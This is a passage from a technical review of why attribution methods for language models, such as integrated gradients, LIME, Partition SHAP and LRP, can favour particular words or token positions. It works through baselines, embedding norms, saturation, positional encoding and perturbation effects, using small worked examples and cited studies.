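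Even where norms follow frequency, their effect on the scores is limited. The median norms in Qwen3.8-27B differ by a factor of about 1.4, so displacement from zero could typically make one token's score about 40% higher than another's. This could decide which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first, and so affect a count of top-1 attributions, but it could not raise a comma above a word whose average gradient is ten times as large.

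Layer normalisation complicates the argument, because it rescales every vector to a standard size. Suppose a model normalises an embedding straight away, so that multiplying the embedding by *c* has no effect on the output. The gradient then obeys

$$\nabla F(c\,x) = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\nabla F(x)$$

An embedding that is 1.4 times as long has a gradient 1.4 times smaller, so the vanilla gradient would give higher scores to tokens with shorter embeddings. If frequent words have shorter embeddings in BERT, this could favour function words. However, BERT adds a position vector to the word's embedding before normalising, so this relationship holds for the sum of the two vectors and only roughly for the word's own embedding.

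Gradient × input has a different problem in such a model. It measures how much the output changes when the embedding gets slightly longer, and here the output does not change. In BERT, lengthening a word's embedding only strengthens it relative to the position vector. This is an odd measure of the word's importance, and may be one reason gradient × input did badly on BERT in the planted-cue tests by Bastings and colleagues.

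Embedding norms plausibly skew attributions, but the evidence is indirect. The closest test is the comparison by Kamp and colleagues, in which IG's final step, multiplying by the displacement from the baseline, raised its lexical bias on ModernBERT. But that step also changes how a token's derivatives cancel, so the norms may not have caused the increase. A better test would take tokens whose replacement changes the output by the same amount and plot each token's score against its distance from the baseline.

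A low score for a frequent word can also be correct. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that the vectors BERT's attention combines were shorter for frequent words. Vector length had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common word. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) also found that BERT discounts frequent words. The relation was stronger in the large version, but it disappeared or reversed in the small ones. To the extent that a model discounts frequent words, low scores for function words reflect how the model treats those words.

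### How a baseline can change the top token

If two tokens contribute 0.4 and 1.2 to the output of a linear model, integrated gradients (IG) with an all-zero baseline gives them exactly these scores. If the baseline is instead a real token that would contribute 1.0 in either position, the scores become 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. Changing the baseline switches which token has the larger score by magnitude, from the second to the first, even though the model is the same.

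Both sets of scores are correct and satisfy completeness. The first pair adds up to 1.6, which is the output of 1.6 minus the baseline output of 0. The second adds up to −0.4, because the baseline output is 2.0. A score of −0.6 means that the output is 0.6 lower than it would be with the baseline token in that place. A heat map rarely shows which baseline was used, so a reader will probably take the strongest colour to mark the most important word.

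Ranking by signed score would have kept the second token on top, because the baseline lowers both scores by the same 1.0. This only works if the baseline token contributes the same amount at every position. Suppose the model gives more weight to the end of the text, so that the baseline token contributes 0.1 at the first position and 1.1 at the second. The scores are then 0.3 and 0.1, and the first token ranks higher by either measure. A baseline token with a strong contribution can therefore lower scores at the positions the model weights most.

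The baseline also determines how far each token is from it. Embeddings of length 1 are all equally far from a zero baseline. If the baseline is instead a token embedding of length 1, an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it is 0.89 away, while one with a similarity of 0.2 is 1.26 away. A token identical to the baseline has no displacement, so it always scores zero.

This last fact directly affects the first and last positions. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, also keep the start, end and padding markers in the baseline. These markers then score zero however much they influence the output. This is the only position effect in this section that follows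 with certainty from the formula.

### Comparing zero, PAD and MASK

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output. The usual choices for text are the zero vector, the padding token (PAD) and the placeholder for hidden words (MASK). *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) measured the model's output for baselines of different lengths.

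| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

At 50 tokens, the output is 0.08 for the MASK baseline and 0.69 for the PAD baseline. If the output for a real text of that length were 3.0, the scores would add up to 2.92 with MASK and 2.31 with PAD. Sinha Roy and Kundu therefore prefer MASK. They suggest that training may have changed the PAD embedding, whereas the MASK embedding was trained to stand for any missing word. For very short texts, neither baseline gives an output near zero.

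An output near zero doesn't prove that a baseline carries no information. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture of a microscope can give the picture a score of zero for "elephant", but the picture would still be a poor baseline. In a classifier with two classes, a probability near zero for one class means a probability near one for the other. A neutral baseline for such a classifier should give a probability of about 0.5, or a logit of about zero.

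Aghababaei and colleagues preferred the zero vector as the baseline for their model, BERTAgent. The model is built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. They compared the zero vector, PAD, MASK and the average of all embeddings as baselines on tweets, film reviews, personal stories and very short posts, using 300 integration steps. All four gave similar results, though MASK was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The zero vector also usually gave the model output closest to zero. MASK came closest to satisfying completeness, with the zero vector slightly behind.

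This seems to contradict the planted-cue tests by Bastings and colleagues, where IG found the single-token cue in film-review sentences far less often with zeros than with MASK or PAD. Those experiments changed only the baseline, so they show that the baseline can cause large errors. However, the two studies ranked tokens differently. In the planted-cue tests, IG with zeros did no better than gradient × input, which often gave the cue an extreme score with the wrong sign. Aghababaei and colleagues used absolute scores, which may have hidden this problem. The models and tasks also differ, so neither result supports a general ranking of baselines.

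Neither study counted scores by position or word class. Aghababaei and colleagues also asked three psychologists to judge the highlighted words in 178 texts, but first removed the highlighting from punctuation and from words with below-average scores. The psychologists' judgements therefore can't show whether IG gave high scores to commas.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that replacing a vector with zeros assumes that zero carries no information. Their method learns a baseline vector instead. They tested it on a small network that decides whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence, for example whether there are more 8s than 1s. They concluded from the network's structure that a correct attribution to its hidden states should divide the credit equally among all the 8s and 1s. The average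 Jensen-Shannon divergence from this answer was 0.27 for integrated gradients (IG), out of a maximum of about 0.69, and 0.00 for their method. IG was clearly wrong here, but the zero vector may not be the cause, because the two methods differ in more than the baseline.

A MASK baseline may be just as unfamiliar to a model. BERT's original training hid about 15% of the tokens, so no training text consisted only of MASK. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all test how a model extrapolates unless its training included them. Their company's model, Steerling-8B, trains on texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked, so MASK has a learned meaning of "nothing here". This makes the baseline familiar, but not the points between MASK and a real word, which they avoid by replacing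 a token outright and measuring the change.

### Saturation, integration steps and unreal inputs

Saturation means that the output has stopped responding to further evidence. Suppose a review contains "great" and "superb", and either word alone would be enough for the maximum score. A comma also has a tiny effect. One such function is

$$F = \min(1,\;x_1 + x_2) + 0.05\,x_3$$

with all three inputs equal to 1. The first two derivatives are zero, because $x_1 + x_2$ is already well above 1, so the vanilla gradient is (0, 0, 0.05) and the comma ranks first. IG passes through the range where the two words still matter and gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.05). Two redundant content words can therefore lose to a punctuation mark under the vanilla gradient even though the comma hardly affects the output.

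Saturation would explain some high scores for punctuation, but nobody has shown that it causes them in trained transformers. The planted-cue tests offer some evidence against it, since the vanilla gradient nearly always found a single decisive token on BERT. No other token could replace the cue in those tests, so they are weaker evidence about redundant words.

IG avoids saturation only if the software samples the path finely enough. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 between 52% and 53% of the way from the baseline to the input, and is flat elsewhere. With 20 equal steps, the software computes the gradient at 50% and 55% but nowhere in between, so it gives every token a score of zero. With 1,000 steps, about ten points fall in the steep part, and the scores add up to nearly 1.

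The output could rise even more sharply if a model normalises each word embedding by itself, with no position vector added. The later layers then receive the same values at every point on the path from zero to the input, except zero itself. The whole change in output therefore happens at the very start of the path, where ordinary step sizes miss it. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output would reveal this error.

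The number of steps seems to have little effect on rankings. Aghababaei and colleagues found almost identical comprehensiveness and sufficiency with 50 to 1,000 steps, although the completeness error kept falling up to about 300. Bastings and colleagues also saw little change between 100 and 1,000 steps in most settings. Having too few steps is therefore unlikely to explain the skews in studies that used a reasonable number. Percentage errors can also be large because the calculation divides by the difference between the two outputs, which can be very small.

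Adding more steps does not help if the points along the path are unsuitable. The vector halfway between MASK and "great" belongs to no word, and every other token in the text is at its own halfway point at the same time. Sinha Roy and Kundu argue that gradients at such points may distort the scores. Their method takes evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for real words near each one and bends the path towards them. It then adjusts any coordinate that would make the path double back, so the final points are close to real words but do not always match them exactly.

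On film-review sentences with DistilBERT, comprehensiveness was 0.389 for their method and 0.248 for IG, and sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.165 against 0.275. On another set of reviews with BERT, comprehensiveness improved only from 0.250 to 0.280, and sufficiency got slightly worse. Their method introduces a new path and a MASK baseline, so the gains can't be credited to the path alone. The tests also masked the top tokens, which may have favoured a method that compares every word with MASK. Even a path through real words doesn't pass through real sentences, because each position changes to a new word without regard to its neighbours. Unreal inputs are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of bias.

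### How position enters the scores

For BERT, software can attribute the output to the word embeddings alone or to the sums of word and position vectors, and the choice can change which token ranks first. In a linear model, for example, the first word might contribute 0.3 and its position vector 0.5, while the second word contributes 0.6 and its position vector 0.1. The first token ranks higher with a zero baseline for the sums, which gives scores of 0.8 and 0.7, but the second ranks higher with a zero baseline for the words alone, which gives 0.3 and 0.6.

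In the second version, only the word embeddings are set to zero. The position vectors stay, so their combined contribution of 0.6 is part of the baseline output. IG still satisfies completeness, but no token receives credit for its position. Even at this "all-zero" baseline, layer normalisation rescales the remaining position vectors to the size of an ordinary input.

ModernBERT and Llama use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights, so there is no position vector to set to zero. If a baseline puts the same token in every position, including those of the markers, attention can only average identical vectors, so every position produces the same result and the order of the tokens has no effect. As the path moves towards the real text, the tokens start to differ and their order begins to matter. IG credits the resulting change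 in output to the tokens' embeddings, so a single score mixes the effects of a word and its position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *Revisiting LRP*. LRP starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network one layer at a time, dividing each value's relevance among the inputs that produced it. A conservation rule requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, much as completeness fixes the total in IG.

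With added position vectors, the input to the first layer is $z_i = E_i + P_i$, where $E_i$ is the word's embedding and $P_i$ its position vector. The natural rule gives the position vector a share in proportion to its size:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose that in one dimension the word supplies 0.6 and the position 0.4, and the sum has a relevance of 1. The word should get 0.6 of that relevance and the position 0.4, so a method that reports only the word's share loses 0.4. If the word supplies 1.5 and the position −0.5, the word's share is 1.5, which is more than the total relevance. Bakish and colleagues state as a general lemma that ignoring the relevance of added position vectors violates conservation.

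Their fix treats every input as a pair of a token and its position. For added position vectors, it uses the rule above. For rotary encoding, the relevance of the rotation in each layer is half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. A token's final score combines the relevance of its embedding with the positional relevance from all layers. This step keeps only positive values, so the scores on the heat map need not add up to the output, even though the rules conserve relevance.

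Bakish and colleagues compared the repaired method with AttnLRP, the version of LRP it builds on. They masked tokens in order of relevance and measured how the output changed. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews, the repair reduced the error in one of the two tests by 14.5%, from 7.629 to 6.521. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the reduction was about 8% for multiple-choice questions and 3% for next-token prediction. They report a 51% gain for the smaller TinyLlama, but that figure matches the variant that uses only positional relevance. In their table, the full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915, and did slightly worse than AttnLRP in the other test.

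Positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of these tests, which suggests that leaving it out loses information. The results are less informative about position bias because Bakish and colleagues did not count how often the scores fell on the first or last tokens. Showing the two kinds of relevance separately would help a reader more than adding them together, because a high score for "great" may come from the word itself or from its position at the end of the text.

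The first token can also have an unusually large displacement inside the network. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found very long hidden vectors, especially at the first token, in models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2 families. Applying IG with a zero baseline to such a layer would multiply the first token's average gradient by a very large displacement. This could contribute to high scores at the start, but the study did not test attributions, and normalisation in later layers may shrink the gradient in proportion.

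### What completeness leaves open

IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other paths also satisfy completeness. For the earlier product *x*₁·*x*₂ with input (2, 3) and a zero baseline, IG gives (3, 3). A path that first raises *x*₁ from 0 to 2 and then *x*₂ from 0 to 3 gives (0, 6), because the output stays at 0 during the first step and rises by 6 during the second. Reversing the order gives (6, 0).

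Suppose a method fills in every text from left to right. Whenever two words affect the output only jointly, as in a product of the two, the later word gets all the credit. This is a pure position bias caused by the method. Yet the method satisfies completeness and three further axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to define the class of path methods. One of these, linearity, requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to equal the same weighted sum of their scores.

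Sundararajan and colleagues rule out such paths with a symmetry axiom. If swapping two inputs never changes the function's output, and the inputs have equal values and equal baselines, they must get equal scores. IG is the only single-path method that guarantees this. But the axiom rarely constrains the scores for text, because transformers distinguish between positions, so swapping two tokens usually changes the output.

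Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to any attribution method that is both complete and linear, including IG and exact Shapley values. Suppose somebody uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, the decision is no better than a random guess in the worst case. For example, a rule that detects 80% of the true cases could also wrongly flag 80% of the others.

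Suppose one function of a single input *x* rises steadily from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 2, while another rises from 0 to 1.5 at *x* = 1.5 and then falls steadily to 1 at *x* = 2. At *x* = 2, a complete method must give *x* a score of 1 for both functions, because both outputs have risen by 1. But if the slopes continue, a slight increase in *x* would raise the first output and lower the second. The vanilla gradient, which is not complete, correctly shows this difference, with values of 0.5 and −1.

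The theorem describes only the worst case over all models in the class, not the average trained classifier, and IG did far better than chance at finding planted cues. The theorem also concerns small changes near the input, whereas IG compares the input with a baseline that may be far away. It does not imply that scores will favour the first token or the comma. When investigating such a skew, it helps to decide what a high score is supposed to predict, such as the effect of replacing the comma, and then measure that effect on the model directly.

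## Why perturbation methods can favour certain words and positions

LIME and Partition SHAP use only the model's output, so the length of an embedding can't enter their scores directly, as it can with Integrated Gradients. But they compute their scores by running the model on altered texts, so the scores depend on which texts the software generates, what it substitutes for a missing word and how it divides the credit.

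### LIME's sampling treats all words alike

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure in detail. For a text with *d* distinct words, LIME draws a number *s* from 1 to *d*, each equally likely, and deletes *s* of the words at random. It makes 5,000 such copies, each missing about half the words on average, and gives each one the weight

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

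where the bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. A copy with a tenth of its words missing has a weight of 0.98, a copy with half missing has 0.50, and a copy with three quarters missing has 0.14. LIME then fits a linear model to the outputs, with a small penalty on large coefficients.

Each altered copy's weight depends on how many words are missing, not on which ones. Neither the sampling nor the weighting favours the first word over the last, or "the" over "dreadful". A systematic skew must therefore come from the model's outputs on the altered copies or from how the software handles repeated words.

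However, random error can hide a skew. The ferret library, which Kamp and colleagues used, makes only as many copies of a text as the square of its number of tokens, up to 5,000, so a text with twenty tokens and two markers gets 484 copies. If no token matters much, as in the experiments with random labels, errors in the fit may decide which one ranks first, and these errors should be about equally likely to favour any position. This may partly explain why LIME's top scores were spread so evenly in those experiments. Running LIME twice on the same texts and counting how often the top token changes would test this.

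### One word or four?

The original LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, whereas ferret masks each position separately. DIANNA, another explanation library, also masks each position separately by default (*Source code for lime_text*).

Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 to its output for each "the" and 0.3 for "superb", and a review contains "the" four times and "superb" once. If LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, "the" scores 0.4 and ranks first. If it masks them separately, each "the" scores 0.1 and "superb" ranks first. Both results are correct, but the first scores the word as a whole and the second scores each token. If software colours all four occurrences of "the" with the joint score of 0.4, the heat map is misleading because it seems to show a total contribution of 1.6.

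Separate masking can also make a repeated word look less important than it is. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas cover models whose output is 1 only if *p* particular words are all present. For long texts and a wide bandwidth, each of these words scores about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. The scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores, so we can use this to work out other rules. If the output is 1 whenever "great" occurs at least once, and it occurs twice, each occurrence scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Deleting both together gives "great" a score of 1. A word that occurs once and adds 0.7 would rank above "great" in the first case and below it in the second.

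Mardaoui and Garreau also consider a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, the formula gives "food" roughly 0.7 and the other two roughly 0.2 each. Deleting "about" from this review changes nothing, because "food" is enough. "About" still gets a positive score because LIME also uses copies of the review in which "food" is missing. This looks like a false positive if the question is which words the original review needed, but the classifier's rule does contain "about".

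### The TF-IDF theorem

Mardaoui and Garreau's main result on word frequency concerns linear classifiers that use TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted by rarity. If word *j* occurs *m*ⱼ times in the text, and *N*ⱼ of the *N* documents in a collection contain it, its TF-IDF value is

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

If the classifier multiplies this value by a coefficient λⱼ, LIME's score for the word is approximately

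$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

This holds when there are many copies, the bandwidth is wide, and no single word in the text dominates the sum under the square root. A word whose coefficient is zero gets a score close to zero.

For example, a collection might contain 999 reviews, and a classifier might have a coefficient of 1 for both "the" and "dreadful". The review to be explained contains "the" six times and "dreadful" once, and the denominator is 20.

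| Word | Occurrences | Reviews containing it | Rarity weight *v* | TF-IDF value | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 6 | 999 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| "dreadful" | 1 | 9 | 5.61 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The common word scores slightly higher than "dreadful" because it is repeated. With three occurrences instead of six, it would score only about half as much as "dreadful". A trained classifier would probably also have a much smaller coefficient for "the". If that coefficient were 0.05, the word's score would be 0.02.

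Mardaoui and Garreau call this behaviour desirable, and for this kind of model they are right. The classifier adds 0.30 for "the" and 0.28 for "dreadful", so LIME ranks them correctly. LIME adds no frequency weighting of its own, because its linear fit uses only whether each word is present. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect LIME to favour rare or common words in a transformer without TF-IDF features.

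The constant 1.36 is approximate, though this doesn't affect the ranking. It is larger than 1 because deleting words shrinks the denominator, which raises the TF-IDF values of the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate it as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, where 1.22 and 1.15 are average increases. These two numbers match the increases calculated from the average share of words kept. Averaging the increases directly gives 4/3 and 6/5, which makes the constant 1.6. With the default bandwidth, the same calculation gives about 1.3, which may be why 1.36 fitted their experiments so well.

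The bandwidth can matter much more than this for other models. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the score for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. A narrow bandwidth makes LIME more like deleting one word at a time. In the example with two occurrences of "great", each would score about 0.37 at the default bandwidth instead of 0.5, and deleting either one alone would give a score of zero.

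### LIME and gradients on a single attention layer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for LIME and gradients on a small attention model. The model has a single layer. Each token *t* has a value vector $v_t$, computed from the sum of its word and position vectors, and receives an attention weight $\alpha_t$. The model averages the value vectors using these weights and multiplies the result by a vector *w* to get the output. In the version with one attention head, LIME's score for a word that occurs once is approximately

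$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\; w\cdot\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha^{h}_t v^{h}_t\big)$$

Here the superscript *h* marks the same quantities for the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. The placeholder would receive the attention weight $\alpha^h_t$ in a text containing only placeholders.

LIME's score is therefore a comparison with the placeholder, much as an IG score is a comparison with the baseline. Suppose every token and placeholder receives an attention weight of 0.1, and *w*·*v* is 2 for "great" and 0 for a comma. If *w*·*v* is also 0 for the placeholder, "great" scores 0.30 and the comma 0. If it is 1 for the placeholder, the scores are 0.15 and −0.15. Ranked by absolute score, the comma now ties with "great", although it contributes nothing to the output. A placeholder that isn't neutral can therefore give neutral tokens large absolute scores, and the size of each score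 depends on how much attention the placeholder would receive in that position, not on how much the token itself receives.

An advantage of comparing a word with a placeholder is that both have the same position vector, so its contribution cancels if they receive the same attention. If the attention weights differ, it doesn't cancel completely. A position that receives more attention can still have larger scores, but in this model that reflects a real preference for that position.

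For gradients, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau obtained an exact formula. Multiplying their gradient by the token's embedding gives the score for gradient × input:

$$\alpha_t\, w\cdot v_t \;+\; \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\;\big(w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)\big)\,(k_t\cdot q)$$

Here, $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, $k_t\cdot q$ is the match between key and query that determines the attention, and $d_{\text{att}}$ is the dimension of those two vectors. LIME and gradient × input measure different things even on this simple model. The first term also appears in LIME's formula, up to a constant, but the second does not. LIME's formula also subtracts a placeholder term, which gradient × input lacks.

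The gradient is also proportional to the token's attention weight. If the tokens' value vectors contribute about equally to the output, the vanilla gradient ranks the tokens by attention alone. A model that attends mostly to the first position would then have its highest vanilla gradient there, whatever the word. LIME would give that word a high score only if replacing it with the placeholder changed the output. The gradient's dependence on attention could explain the strong position bias of the vanilla gradient in the random-label experiments, but real transformers have many layers, and attention in one layer no longer determines the gradient.

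The formula for LIME assumes a long text with no repeated words, but in the researchers' experiments it also matched LIME well on texts of a few dozen tokens, some with repeated words. The model has no skip connections, and attention is its only non-linear step. The researchers warn that the approximation errors could build up over several layers.

### How Partition SHAP's tree can favour a position

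Partition SHAP starts with the whole text and splits it repeatedly into two groups. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a compact formula for the resulting scores. For token *i* in a group *T* that splits into *T*₁ and *T*₂, where *T*₁ contains *i*,

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

*Q* is the set of present tokens outside *T*. At each split, the formula averages the case where the other group is completely present and the case where it is completely absent. When only token *i* is left, its score is the change in output from adding it to *Q*.

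Suppose a review contains "great", "superb" and "excellent", and any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. The words are interchangeable, so exact Shapley values give each one third. Suppose instead that the tree first separates "excellent" from the other two. "Excellent" raises the output by 1 if the other two are absent and by 0 if they are present, so it scores one half. "Great" raises the output only if both "excellent" and "superb" are absent, which happens in one of four equally weighted cases, so it scores one quarter, as does "superb". If the tree had separated "great" first, "great" would have scored one half.

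This bias comes entirely from the method, since the model treats the words identically. If the tree groups neighbouring tokens, the word that gets the extra credit depends on where the tree splits the text. However, the problem arises only when at least three tokens act jointly. Two tokens share their joint effect equally under any tree, because each is present in half of the cases used to score the other.

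A perfectly balanced tree would treat all tokens alike in this example, but twenty tokens can't form one because 20 is not a power of two. In the most even tree possible, twelve tokens are four splits from the top and eight are five. If any one token were enough for the full output, the twelve nearer the top would score 1/16 each and the other eight only 1/32. This twofold difference could easily decide the top-1 attribution when no token matters much more than the others. Whether it favours the start or the end of the text depends on where the shorter branches are.

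Users can supply their own tree, but according to SHAP's documentation, the default is the grouping built into the component that masks the text. ferret uses this default, so the tree could have contributed to the position skews that Kamp and colleagues measured for Partition SHAP. No known study compares the shape of the tree with the positions of high-scoring tokens in text. A simple study could run Partition SHAP twice on the same texts and model, once with the default tree and once with its mirror image. Any change in the scores would come from the tree.

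Rashid and colleagues provide related evidence from images. They applied the same formula to the same pictures using two kinds of tree, one that cuts the image into rectangles and one that groups pixels of similar colour. The explanations were visibly different, and the colour-based tree needed fewer splits to find the object. This shows that grouping matters in practice, but pixels don't have a first-to-last order like the words in a text.

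The software may also stop before it reaches single tokens. Rashid and colleagues explain that practical versions have a fixed budget of model runs and always split the group with the largest total score next. If a group is never split, the software divides its score equally among its tokens. If one group contains "great", worth 0.5, and "dull", worth −0.5, its total is zero, so it may stay whole and both words would score zero. This is mainly a risk for long texts, where the budget is small compared with the number of tokens.

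*TextGenSHAP* (2023) describes an earlier Shapley method for text that lets a token form groups only with its neighbours, so it captures interactions only between adjacent phrases. If a "not" changes the meaning of a word much later in the sentence, the method may miss their joint effect, which it would capture if the two words were adjacent.

### Texts unlike the training data

Removing words from a text can change the model's output both because the words' contribution is lost and because the remaining text is odd. With LIME the remaining text can be very odd, since half the words are missing on average. The version of LIME in ferret also masks the start and end markers at random and sets their scores to zero afterwards. BERT's classifier uses the start position, so in about half of the copies its input comes from a mask instead of the usual marker.

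Removing a word can lower the output because the text looks odd, but this biases the ranking only if it affects some words more than others. If it lowered the output by 0.01 for every missing word, LIME would add 0.01 to every word's score and the order would stay the same. But some deletions are odder than others. Deleting "a" from "a very good film" breaks the grammar, while deleting "very" leaves normal English. If a model reacts to broken grammar, function words and final full stops could therefore score highly even if they contributed little to the output for the intact text. This explanation for a lexical bias is plausible, but none of the studies discussed so far separates the effect of broken grammar from a word's contribution to the original output.

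Software can either delete a word and close the gap or replace it with a placeholder (masking), and each choice may affect positions differently. Deleting the first of twenty words moves the other nineteen forward by one place, while deleting the last moves none. In a model with learned position vectors, such as BERT, early deletions therefore change more of the input. A model with rotary encoding uses the distance between words, and deleting a word shortens the distance between every word before it and every word after it. Leaving aside any start and end markers, this affects 90 pairs for the tenth word and none for the first or last. Deletion could therefore inflate scores at the start of a text in the first kind of model and in the middle in the second. Masking avoids this because the other words stay where they are, but it adds a token that may or may not mean something to the model.

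*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared deletion and masking on Tev1-0.8B, a small decoder-only model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The table gives comprehensiveness for natural language inference with three possible answers. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highest-scored words are removed. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word subsets, and S1-SHAP does the same with log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of probabilities.

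| Method | Deletion | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| S1-SHAP | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.297 |

Delaunay attributes the lower values under masking to the placeholder, "[MASK]", which the underlying model never saw in its original training. In contrast, removing words in random order lowered the probability more with masking (0.297) than with deletion (0.195). This supports the explanation, because it suggests that the placeholder itself disturbs the output. Under masking, S1-SHAP's lead over random order shrank from 0.469 to 0.301. The same pattern appeared with a yes-or-no question and on a set of invented medical cases.

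The description of the method suggests that Delaunay used the placeholder both to compute the scores and to test them. If so, the decline could come from worse rankings, a less reliable test or both. The results also come from one small model and 100 inputs. BERT's training data did include its mask token, though never in as many as half the positions of a text, so masking may do less harm with BERT.

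S1-SHAP addresses saturation, which affects perturbation methods as well as gradients. In Delaunay's example, deleting one of two warning signs from a medical note lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Sampling errors or the effects of an odd text can easily hide such a small change, and an irrelevant word may then rank above the warning sign. Using log-odds makes the change visible without any extra runs of the model.

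Perturbation methods can also replace a missing word with another real word. In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) choose a random word with the same part of speech and, if the original is positive or negative, the opposite sentiment. For instance, "great" may become "awful". The resulting texts contain no placeholders, but they can still be strange. One altered version of "poor drinks, decent food, great service" has "boost" in place of "food" and "house" in place of "service".

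The choice of replacement also favours certain words. If "great" adds 2 to the output and "awful" subtracts 2, replacing "great" with "awful" changes the output by 4, whereas replacing it with a neutral adjective changes it by 2. Sentiment words therefore get larger scores when they are replaced with their opposites, while "the" is replaced with another determiner and usually scores close to zero. In a film review, the highlighted words will look sensible even if the classifier relies partly on how often "the" occurs.

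## Position profiles in generative language models

Most of the models in the experiments so far were encoder classifiers. Generative language models such as GPT-2 and Llama write text by predicting one token at a time, and an attribution for such a model usually explains the logit of the next token. These models are decoder-only, with a causal mask that lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask treats positions differently, because every later token can attend to the first token, while the first can attend only to itself. Even a perfectly faithful method might therefore give uneven scores across positions, and the problem is to find out how uneven they should be.

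### Ten words at a time

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures how attribution varies with position in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The first two use learned position vectors and the other two use rotary encoding. The study moves a ten-word window, one word at a time, through eight texts of 310 to 957 words (spoken stories, Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts). The model receives only the words in the window and predicts what comes next.

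Every word therefore appears once in each of the ten positions, except some near the edges of the text, which the researchers dropped. As with the three sentences in six orders, a word that scores highly wherever it stands can't raise one position's scores above another's.

The attribution method, layer conductance, applies the idea of Integrated Gradients (IG) inside the network. For position *s* in layer ℓ, the score is

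$$C_\ell(s)=\sum_d\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the logit of the next token and $h_{\ell,s}$ is the vector at that position and layer. As α runs from 0 to 1, the input embeddings move from all zeros to their real values. The first factor is how sensitive the output is to the vector, and the second is how fast the vector changes along the path. By the chain rule, the scores of all positions in a layer add up to the total change in the logit, so every layer has its own version of completeness. When applied to the input embeddings, the method is the same as IG and depends on the baseline in the same way.

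Rahimi and colleagues rescaled the scores in each ten-word window to add up to 1 and averaged them over all words at each position. They summarised the resulting profile with the recency fraction, which is the last two words' share of the total score, and the primacy fraction, which is the first two words' share. An even spread would give 0.2 for both.

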